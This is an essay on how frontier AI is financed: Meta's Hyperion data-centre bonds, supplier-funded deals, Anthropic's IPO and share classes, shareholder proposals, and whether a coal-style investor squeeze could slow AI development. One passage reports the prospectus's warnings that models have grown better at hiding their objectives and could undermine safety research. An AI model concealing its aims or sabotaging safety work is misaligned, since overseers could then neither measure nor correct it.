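Meta sought lenders in 2025, and by September they were in a bidding war. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) credits Meta's guarantee with starting it. Beignet sold the bonds in October. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion of them, according to Fortune (2025), and Meta named PIMCO, a large bond manager, as another buyer.

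Meta will rent the campus from June 2029 under four-year leases that it can renew, for up to 20 years in total. Leases on data centres this large usually last at least ten years, according to the property news site Bisnow. The blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, explains that breaking the 20 years into short leases keeps rating agencies from counting the whole commitment as Meta's debt. It also lets Meta leave if it needs less computing power than expected.

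The bondholders need rent for much longer than four years, so Meta guaranteed the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. For example, if Meta had guaranteed $20 billion and left after eight years, when the campus was worth $12 billion, it would pay the missing $8 billion, up to a cap.

The other known terms also protect the lenders. If construction runs late, Meta must still start paying rent, but it gets the money back gradually as credits. Meta also pays any construction costs above 105 per cent of the budget, so on a $27 billion budget the joint venture would cover at most $1.35 billion of any overrun.

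None of these terms concerns AI safety. Meta could train a dangerous model at Hyperion, skip its safety tests and release it publicly without breaching the terms. The bondholders have little financial reason to ask for safety terms, because their repayment depends on whether Meta can pay, and they would receive the same interest whatever Meta trained there.

A refusal could have made a difference only before October 2025. BlackRock's $3 billion was about a ninth of the debt, and the losing bidders would probably have supplied it instead. If every private credit fund had refused, Meta could have built Hyperion with its own cash and ordinary bonds, as it does for most of its data centres, but it would have had to report more debt. Now that the bonds have been sold, a holder that changes its mind can only sell them to another investor.

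### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of the money comes from companies that want AI developers as customers. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which then spends it all on the chip maker's products. The chip maker gets its cash back and can report $10 billion of sales. It also owns part of the developer, though the shares will be worth little if demand for AI is lower than expected.

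Anthropic relies on this kind of funding. Alongside its IPO, it privately sold $26 billion of shares, all to seven chip and cloud companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, calculates that Google and AMD had already promised to provide $12.5 billion of this later, on certain conditions. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of the shares and has offered to lend Anthropic money for the rent.

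Suppliers also lend their credit ratings by offering guarantees. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Google has guaranteed Anthropic's leases on data centres in Kentucky, which makes it easier for the sites' developers to borrow. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion at a campus in Ohio, payable if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to pay. *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes chip makers guaranteeing the resale value of chips that a customer has pledged as security for a loan.

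A supplier that refused would be harder to replace than a bondholder, particularly if it withheld its chips as well as its money. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and about $70.7 billion of them fall due in the year from October 2026. Losing a guarantor could make future leases more expensive or impossible to obtain. But suppliers also have more to lose from refusing than other financiers do, because they would be turning away a customer. If AMD withdrew, Nvidia or Google would have an obvious reason to take its place. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights over when Anthropic can draw on their financing, but this doesn't show they have used those rights to pressure the company.

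### Venture rounds and public share sales

Before its public offering, Anthropic raised money from venture capital funds and other large investors. Its latest private round, in May 2026, raised $65 billion and valued the company at $965 billion. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, take part in such rounds. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025, as did the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

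An investor's refusal affects the developer directly, because the developer may not yet earn enough to pay for its own growth. Other venture funds, suppliers and sovereign funds are the most likely to replace that investor. Sovereign funds are hard for campaigners to influence because they answer to governments, some of which want their own AI industry, rather than to savers who might object.

Public share sales reach many more potential buyers. Established companies use them too, and Google covered part of its cash shortfall in the summer of 2026 by selling stock, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicts that most large investors will hold all the leading AI companies, much like an index fund. Such investors have little reason to refuse one company's shares because it is less careful than its rivals.

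Researchers and investors differ on how much this outside money matters. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of computing power for frontier AI. Brill, who manages investment-grade bonds at Invesco and so has a professional interest in their importance, argues in *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (2026) that credit may determine how fast AI advances. The two views are compatible, because lenders may be willing to fund everything the companies want to build today and still be able to slow them down if many refused at once.

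### What are lenders afraid of?

If many lenders leave at once, it will most likely be because they fear losing their money, a risk central banks have been warning about since the borrowing took off. In January, the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) called the risks to financial stability moderate, but said the boom depended on AI companies meeting high earnings expectations. In July, the Bank of England warned of a possible stock market bubble and of AI companies' increasingly complex and opaque debt, as Taaffe-Maguire (2026) reports in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*. It estimates the hyperscalers' total potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt and contractual commitments.

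The Fed's first detailed look at data-centre borrowing, published in November, found that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and electricity companies. When the New York Fed surveyed 23 people in the financial industry that autumn, 87 per cent named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50 per cent of a similar group in the spring. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said the complexity of the financing could make a panic worse because it was "hard to know where risk resides".

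The Fed also counted more than $3 trillion of leases, purchase contracts and guarantees at the five hyperscalers, Broadcom and Nvidia. It says this figure isn't directly comparable with debt, because it adds up payments due over many years without discounting them. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from company filings and found that most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, and only about 4 per cent was guarantees for other companies. The Fed still considers the banking system sound.

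Barr has also spoken about other dangers from AI, including risks to trading and cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns of AI risks to financial system* (2026). These are closer to public harm, but a central bank studies them mainly for their effects on the financial system. Bond investors have even narrower concerns, and increasingly ask whether a project will be finished, how well the lease protects them and what they could seize in a default, according to 中财网's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026).

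A lender worried about repayment may even prefer the more dangerous course. Suppose an AI developer owes $5 billion in rent and interest this year and expects to have $6 billion in cash to pay it. Its engineers find that a new model can help users make biological weapons, and they ask for six months to fix it. The delay would cost $2 billion in lost sales and leave the developer $1 billion short. Unless the lender expects an attack or a lawsuit before the loan is due, the lender is more likely to be repaid if the developer releases the model now.

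## What has investor influence over AI companies done so far?

Lenders mostly want AI companies to repay them. Donors and shareholders have sometimes wanted a say in how a developer is run, and a few have got one. Some used that influence to press for safety, but the investors with the most money have mainly had commercial aims.

### Early money with safety in mind

In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory with pledges of up to $1 billion from other donors, so the grant was a small part of its funding. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to influence how OpenAI approached safety, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement.

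The seat did not stop OpenAI from becoming more commercial. Karnofsky was still a director in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft. He left in 2021. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, and in 2023 she was one of the four directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on existential risk, also invested in AI developers. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names him among Anthropic's first backers, and in 2021 he led a $124 million funding round for the company. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. No leading developer, including Anthropic, announced a pause.

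Tallinn's money may have mattered more by helping Anthropic to exist. That reduced the risk if Anthropic has made its rivals more careful, but increased it if Anthropic has made them hurry. Nobody can observe how those rivals would have behaved over the past five years without Anthropic, so it is hard to know which happened.

Safety-minded investors also have little control over who owns their shares next. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried said he wanted to reduce the dangers of AI, invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022. FTX collapsed that year. When its administrators began selling the shares in 2024, the largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds. The shares carried no votes, which limited either owner's influence over Anthropic.

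### Sam Altman's return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote on the dismissal. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI without getting a board seat, whereas Open Philanthropy had got one for $30 million.

But Microsoft could put pressure on the board through OpenAI's staff. It offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back within four days and that most of the directors who had removed him left.

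An independent review found that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not out of concern about safety. Investors therefore did not overrule a safety decision, but they did help reverse a decision that the board had full legal authority to make. A board that halted a profitable but dangerous model could face the same opposition from staff and investors.

### SoftBank's deadline

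SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, used its money as leverage more openly. In March 2025 it agreed to provide or arrange up to $40 billion for OpenAI, but said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. A non-profit still controlled OpenAI's for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns, and SoftBank wanted ordinary shares in a conventional company instead.

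SoftBank got most of what it wanted. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and removed the limit on returns. OpenAI's managers also wanted to restructure, so SoftBank's condition probably did more to speed up the change than to cause it.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, pushed in the other direction. In May 2025, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped a plan that would have ended the non-profit's control. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the business and can appoint and remove all of its directors. Stokel-Walker reports that a memorandum with California also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's safety thresholds.

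It is uncertain how freely the foundation will use these powers, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Ordinarily, Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

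The public officials won a power to stop dangerous releases without investing any money, while the largest investor had not asked for any such power.

### AI on the ballot

Shareholders in listed technology companies can file resolutions, a more modest tool. Wenger, in *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, written for the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, counts nine US proposals in 2024 that explicitly dealt with a company's use of AI, and nine more in 2025. For 2026, Boardroom Alpha's *2026 Proxy Season Scorecard* (2026) counts eight such proposals at four companies, according to UAO Research (2026), an AI-assisted newsletter for large investors. The scorecard covers meetings up to 21 May, before Meta and Alphabet held theirs.

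Shareholder proposals on AI have held up better than most. The total number of environmental and social proposals fell for a second year, to 275 by the end of June 2026, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (2026).

Early shareholder votes on AI proposals were encouraging for a new subject. In December 2023, 21 per cent of votes at Microsoft backed a resolution asking the company to report on misinformation produced by AI, according to Fortune (2024). Two months later, 37.5 per cent of votes at Apple backed a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI, according to Sustainable Investor.

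Later proposals have won less support. UAO Research reports that the AI proposals it names from 2025, at Apple, Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Lyft, won single-digit to low-teens percentages of the vote, and that a proposal on AI bias at IBM won 2.4 per cent in April 2026. *Meta AGM Results*, a blogger's summary of the count Meta filed, shows that the most popular AI proposal at Meta that May, on oversight of how the company uses data for AI, won 10.2 per cent. UAO Research mistakenly reports that a proposal on AI governance won about 27 per cent there. The proposal that won 27.1 per cent was for yearly votes on executive pay.

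A shareholder resolution can succeed without winning a vote. The AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, withdrew its resolutions at Disney and Comcast after both companies agreed to disclose more about their use of AI, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Investors have had similar results on climate change, where companies often agree to publish information but seldom agree to give up business.

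### Has any resolution concerned catastrophe?

*A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra) lists subjects that proposals have covered, including privacy, child safety, misinformation, targeted advertising, job losses, water use and weapons development. Catastrophic risk is not on the list. The list is not exhaustive, but it is broad, because it counts many proposals at AI companies that do not mention AI.

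A few proposals use the language of catastrophe. In one recorded in PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks*, Alphabet shareholders complained that the company was developing generative AI "without addressing the existential threats posed by the technology", but they asked for a report on misinformation. Open MIC's *'Existential Risks'* likewise describes requests for reports on misinformation at Alphabet and Meta.

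Shareholders could ask for something more relevant to catastrophic risk without burdening the company much. They might ask Alphabet to publish test results before each major release on whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and to say in advance which results would stop the release. Even an investor worried only about lawsuits could support this.

Recent shareholder proposals have moved closer to addressing military uses of AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest, backed a resolution on oversight of Alphabet's government AI contracts. The resolution cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. Norway's parliament had suspended the fund's ethical exclusions seven months earlier, partly so the fund would not have to sell its shares in companies like Alphabet, but the fund can still vote those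 shares.

Other investors have asked who on Alphabet's board is responsible for the harm AI might do. In October 2025 the board removed civil and human rights from the duties of its audit committee, according to SHARE, a Canadian organisation that works with investors. Microsoft and Meta have each given a board committee the job of overseeing AI.

### Founders with most of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg can defeat any proposal at Meta by himself. His shares carry ten votes each, and UAO Research puts his voting power at about 61 per cent. Because some other shareholders did not vote, he cast about 69 per cent of the votes on the AI proposals in May 2026. If every other voter had supported the proposals, they would have received about 31 per cent.

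*Meta AGM Results* recalculates each result without his shares, assuming that he followed the board's recommendations.

| Vote at Meta, May 2026 | Official support | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of data use for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Generative AI chatbots and data protection | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| The two-class share structure | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Re-election of director John Elkann | 82.7% | 44.6% |

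Zuckerberg's control of Meta preserved its share structure and kept a director whom most of the other votes opposed. The AI proposals would have failed even without his votes. IBM has no controlling founder, and its shareholders rejected the proposal on AI bias by a far wider margin. Most shareholders, or the managers who vote for them, do not yet want the measures in these proposals.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin similarly control Alphabet, with just over half the votes. Elon Musk held roughly four-fifths of the votes in SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, in the years before SpaceX went public in June 2026. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to hold at least $1 million of shares or 3 per cent of the votes to submit a proposal.

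UAO Research suggests that investors focus on companies where each share has one vote, because a coalition of shareholders can win a vote there. Microsoft and Amazon are the obvious candidates. At Meta and Alphabet, shareholders would have to persuade the founders.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic's initial public offering gave investors another chance to influence a developer, because the company was asking them for new money. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company shared this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

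Some of the warnings were quite specific. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a model with bad aims could undermine that research. The models have also become better at hiding their objectives, which could make their safety harder to measure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent.

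None of this appears to have deterred buyers. The shares sold at $83, reportedly above Anthropic's initial price range, and rose 17 per cent on their first day. The banks also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares from the company, Anthropic announced when the sale closed.

The offering gave each buyer less leverage than its size suggests. A large investor can negotiate terms in a private funding round, but in a public offering every buyer must accept the terms in the prospectus or stay out. A pension fund that refused 10 million shares would have withheld $830 million, less than 1 per cent of the sale. Changing the terms would have required enough large investors to tell the banks beforehand that they would buy only if Anthropic strengthened its safeguards.

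Anthropic could also have managed for a while without the money from its offering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, puts the company's funds before the offering at $131 billion, well above the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from October 2026. A failed offering would have threatened Anthropic's later expansion more than its survival.

### What the buyers received

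The public bought one of five share classes. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, from a single share | No |
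| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

The founders own about a tenth of the company but have just over half of the votes. They would keep that majority even if they gave away most of their shares, and each has pledged to donate 80 per cent. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses once the number of founders at the company has been below three for 90 days.

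Nvidia, Google and the other suppliers that bought $26 billion of stock alongside the offering received Class N shares, which carry no votes, even though Anthropic would struggle to replace their chips and computing power. Any influence they have must therefore come from their contracts.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to protect Anthropic's mission, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". It has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors and appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. In late October the trustees were Neil Shah, a global health executive; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees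 look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

The trust's power has limits. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a committee of Anthropic's board can refuse one particular director among the trust's four and let employees vote instead. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that shareholders can dissolve the trust if all seven founders agree and a majority of votes supports it.

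Roberto Tallarita, whose study of index funds found that they have weak incentives on climate change, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. OpenAI's staff and investors allied against its board in a similar way in 2023, though they had no legal right to overrule it.

### Who could delay a dangerous model?

Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus differ on who can stop a release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, writes that the filing shows who can pause a release. But the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring such decisions to go to the board. The trust can replace directors who ignore it, but doing so may be too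 slow to stop a model due out within a week.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis contrasts this with Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors had to accept, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public's interests.

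The same law gives cautious investors a limited way to challenge directors. In Delaware, shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose if together they own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Winning would be much harder, because courts accept a decision that directors made on good information and without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person could have approved it. ABC News also reports that Anthropic has wide freedom in how it measures whether it is benefiting humanity.

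### Did investors ignore the risk or accept the safeguards?

Investors may have read the offering's warning about human extinction and bought the shares anyway because they cared only about growth. They may instead have treated the warning as a legal formality. Risk warnings protect a company from lawsuits, and firms going public commonly publish very long lists of them, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

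The other reading is more favorable to the investors. They agreed to buy shares in a company whose directors may sacrifice profit for safety, and gave up the votes that might have let them stop the directors from doing so. The prospectus stated that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the outcome of any shareholder vote. Axios had suggested that the public benefit form could lead some investors to value the shares less, but any such investors were too few to keep the price down.

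But buyers often accept weak voting rights in technology companies that have no safety mission. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology firms that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with more than one class have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. An investor who knew this had a good reason to buy Anthropic shares without considering safety.

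Third, an investor could fully believe Amodei's estimate and still pay $83, because money would be worthless to them after extinction. If people survived a disaster, limited liability would cap shareholders' losses at the roughly $1.5 trillion their shares were worth at the offering.

The price cannot show which of these explanations is right. If the founders tried to dissolve the trust, the change in share price would be a better test. Investors who value the trust as protection against a disaster should sell. A rise in the price would probably mean that investors had seen the trust mainly as a threat to profits.

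### Pressure without votes

Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sell their shares, and the people who make safety decisions would lose a lot of money if the share price fell. According to NPR, Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, or about $44 million each on average. If delaying a new model by six months cut the share price by 10 per cent, the average employee would lose about $4.4 million on paper. Each founder has a stake worth more than $20 billion and would lose more than $2 billion, though most of that would otherwise have gone to charity.

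Employees had large stakes before the offering, but now they can see the loss every day and sell some of their shares. Sharma asks whether anyone would still have the authority to pause a release after the company missed a revenue target.

At the Nasdaq, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not give in to business pressure. The money from the offering could help it keep that promise by making a delay easier to afford. But Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier model development on its own, because a slowdown would work only if the whole industry took part. Anthropic's investors have not asked it to go further.

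### Campaigns now forming

Investors have begun to organise around AI, mostly over harms short of catastrophe. Mishra reports that members of the World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition for ethical AI managed more than $8.5 trillion by February 2024. In a survey that Wenger reports, 65 per cent of American investors said every company should disclose how its board oversees AI, but the votes at Meta suggest that many of them will not support a specific proposal. The largest asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, have also pulled back from environmental proposals, such as those filed in 2026 about the electricity that AI uses, according to Insurance Journal.

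Some campaigners are turning to investors in private companies, including the 182 pension funds that the Business and Human Rights Centre identified. The petition against AI share sales asks institutions not to invest at all. Others want asset owners such as pension funds to keep investing, but only in companies that meet standards for oversight.

A pension fund would have to set such a condition before it committed its money, because the money is then usually tied up for about ten years. When it joins a venture fund, it can sign a side letter, a private agreement that might bar the manager from investing its money in any developer that refuses outside safety tests.

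SoftBank had leverage because it alone could withhold $20 billion unless the company made a specific change by a deadline. A pension fund that puts $200 million into a $4 billion venture fund supplies 5 per cent of the money. If it asks for a safety condition, the manager can probably find another investor who sets no conditions. The manager would have more reason to accept if funds supplying half of the money insisted on the same wording.

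## Would a coal-style squeeze work on frontier AI?

AI companies can easily replace a single pension fund that asks for safety terms, so campaigners would need many financiers to act at once, as most of the banks that financed coal eventually did. Frontier AI companies now borrow far more than coal companies ever have, but the coal policies worked under conditions that mostly don't hold for AI.

| Step or condition | Coal | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
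|---|---|---|
| **Step 1:** financiers act | Many banks adopted policies and lent less | Campaigners have asked, but the banks they petitioned still ran the Anthropic IPO |
| Most lenders take part | Banks with policies had supplied 60% of the debt | Bond funds, private credit, suppliers and governments would have to join the banks |
| Borrowers have few substitutes | Small companies struggled to find new lenders | Investors compete to fund AI |
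| **Step 2:** other money does not replace theirs | Largely true | Probably false |
| The company depends on debt | Yes | Developers need outside money, much of it equity; hyperscalers still pay mostly from profits |
| Output is sensitive to funding | Yes, for ageing power stations | Slightly sensitive to the price of money, very sensitive to losing it |
| **Step 3:** the company changes | Power stations closed sooner | It might build less, or cut safety work first |
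| **Step 4:** total harm falls | By roughly 1% of coal power's emissions | Uncertain, because rivals may speed up |

The biggest obstacle is that other investors would replace those who withdrew. In June, Fortune (2026) described investors so absorbed by AI that founders in other fields had trouble raising money. Some investors also buy shares without choosing to. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, explains that recent deregulation lets huge newly listed companies enter public pensions and retirement accounts quickly. A pension fund's trustees could refuse to buy at the IPO and still own the shares soon afterwards through the fund's index tracker. The tracker's purchase helps support the price at which the company can next sell shares.

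### How much would dearer debt matter?

Suppose lenders do act, and charge two percentage points more on debt that pays for 70 per cent of a $10 billion project. If shareholders still expect the same return, the overall cost of capital rises by 1.4 points, from 8 to 9.4 per cent. An owner who recovers the cost in equal yearly payments needs

yearly payment = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the cost of capital and n is the number of years the project lasts.

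| $10 billion spent on | Life | Yearly payment at 8% | Yearly payment at 9.4% | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coal power station | 40 years | $839 million | $967 million | 15% |
| Data-centre buildings and power supply | 20 years | $1,019 million | $1,127 million | 11% |
| AI chips | 5 years | $2,505 million | $2,598 million | 3.7% |
| A whole AI campus, two-thirds of it chips | Mixed | $2,009 million | $2,107 million | 4.9% |

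These figures assume payments at the end of each year, no tax, no construction delays and no final resale value. They also leave out fuel, electricity and staff, so total costs would rise by smaller percentages.

More expensive debt raises the coal plant's yearly cost by a larger percentage because most of its yearly payment is a return to financiers. Most of the yearly payment on chips repays their purchase price, because they wear out or become obsolete within a few years. Lenders would have to charge about eight percentage points more, instead of two, to raise the yearly cost of chips by 15 per cent. Hyperscalers also rely less on debt than the example assumes. Bonds could have covered at most 37 per cent of their spending in 2026. If debt paid for that share of the chips, the two extra points would add only 2 per cent to the yearly cost.

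The short life of chips gives lenders one advantage. A coal plant can run for decades on money it raised once, while an AI company has to buy new chips every few years. If financiers refused outright to fund a company that depended on them, and kept refusing, it would lose computing power it already had as its chips aged. An outright refusal is also the closer comparison to coal, because coal companies suffered mainly from being able to borrow less, according to Green and Vallée.

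Delay also raises costs far more than a higher interest rate does. If $10 billion of chips sat idle for the first of their five years, the owner would have to recover the cost in four years, raising the yearly payment by 30 per cent. Wilkins (2026), in *Protests Against Data Centers Are Now Threatening $130 Billion*, reports that local opposition to data centres is starting to have a financial effect. Companies can avoid some of this cost by ordering chips only when a building is nearly ready. Still, residents who delay a planning permit may hurt a project's finances more than lenders who charge two percentage points more, and they give every lender a commercial reason to hesitate.

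### Refusing shares in a very large industry

The formula that Berk and van Binsbergen use for share divestment makes the effect proportional to the industry's size, so refusing a large industry's shares has more effect. It also costs the investor more, because it leaves a bigger hole in the portfolio. In the same kind of model, an investor who refuses an industry's shares loses roughly

yearly loss = ½ × MRP × V² × (1 − ρ²)

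where MRP is the market risk premium, V is the industry's share of the stock market and ρ is its correlation with everything else. The loss is the guaranteed return that the investor would give up to have its old portfolio back. The next table assumes a risk premium of 6 per cent, a correlation of 0.8 and an industry as volatile as the whole market.

| Industry's share of the stock market | Rise in its cost of equity if 10% of wealth refuses | Yearly loss to each refusing investor |
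|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.24 basis points | 0.01 basis points |
| 10% | 2.4 basis points | 1.1 basis points |
| 30% | 7.2 basis points | 9.7 basis points |

An investor that shuns an industry making up 30 per cent of the market has 30 times as much effect as one that shuns an industry making up 1 per cent, but bears 900 times the cost. For a $100 billion pension fund, the annual loss rises from about $110,000 to $97 million. These figures cover only the extra risk of a less diversified portfolio. If AI companies go on to earn more than investors now expect, the fund will miss those profits too.

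A rise of 7.2 basis points in the cost of equity would be too small to stop a data centre from being built. Raising it by even 28 basis points would require investors with 30 per cent of all wealth to refuse to invest.

### Does someone else simply step in?

People who fear an AI catastrophe have argued on internet forums about how much one investor's money matters, often while deciding whether to own AI shares themselves. One side says that a company that gets money from one investor raises less from others, so it ends up with only slightly more money on slightly better terms. On this view, someone who supplies a billionth of the year's AI funding adds much less than a billionth to the danger. The other side says that one investor's dollar encourages others to invest and gives the company more to borrow against, so a refusal could cost the company more than the sum withheld.

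When an investor withdraws money from a company, how much of it others replace depends on how strongly they and the company respond to a higher return. Suppose an investor withdraws $100 million, and each 1 per cent increase in the return leads other investors to supply 9 per cent more money and the company to seek 1 per cent less. The other investors will then replace $90 million, and the company will raise $10 million less than it would have. If they supplied only 1 per cent more, the company would raise $50 million less.

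Nobody in the dispute has measured these responses for AI. Replacement was probably close to complete at Anthropic's IPO, where demand was strong. It may be much less complete in a start-up's first funding round, when a well-known investor's refusal can deter others. People who care about safety may therefore have had the most influence over AI companies when they were small, and several of these people chose to invest.

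Some people on the forums defend owning AI shares as a hedge. The shares should do well if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work would most need the money. Others reply that someone whose savings depend on AI may become less willing to support slowing it down.

### Who would feel it first?

Governments can replace private money. Funds belonging to Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have already bought shares in Anthropic. A government that wants its own AI industry, or fears a rival's, could fund a developer that every private bank had refused.

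Rivals abroad are a related problem. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI developers said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic added that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far companies in democracies can slow down, and that wider global agreement is unlikely.

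Stopping one developer could still help. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. If one closes and nothing else changes, that chance falls to 7.8 per cent. But if its staff and customers move to the other four and raise each one's risk to 2.5 per cent, it returns to 9.6 per cent.

A squeeze could also hurt a cautious developer more than a reckless one. Suppose the cautious developer gets 60 per cent of its money from outside financiers and the reckless one gets 10 per cent. If financiers cut their funding of both by a quarter, the cautious developer loses 15 per cent of its budget and the reckless one loses 2.5 per cent. Alphabet can pay for much of its AI from advertising, while Anthropic depends heavily on investors. Action Network's petition asks investors to boycott Anthropic and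 points out that Anthropic's own chief executive has called for slowing down.

Anthropic's critics dispute that it is the cautious developer. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reports their complaint that the company has retreated on its promises about regulation. Even if they are right, financiers who wanted to reduce danger would have to judge which developers were the most dangerous. The financial pressure would still fall hardest on those with the least cash, and a developer short of money might spend less on safety tests, which bring in no revenue.

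### What would a delay be worth?

Supporters of a squeeze have some good replies. Frontier AI has far fewer companies to watch than coal, where Green and Vallée studied 486. Developers also need enormous amounts of money. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with bills that large will have to keep raising money from investors, and the hyperscalers have begun to need outside money too.

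Rosenbacke and colleagues are less hopeful about the same commitments, arguing that the investors funding them are betting on speed and will not let the companies slow down. A developer that owes this much is easier for new investors to influence, but it also has more to lose by pausing.

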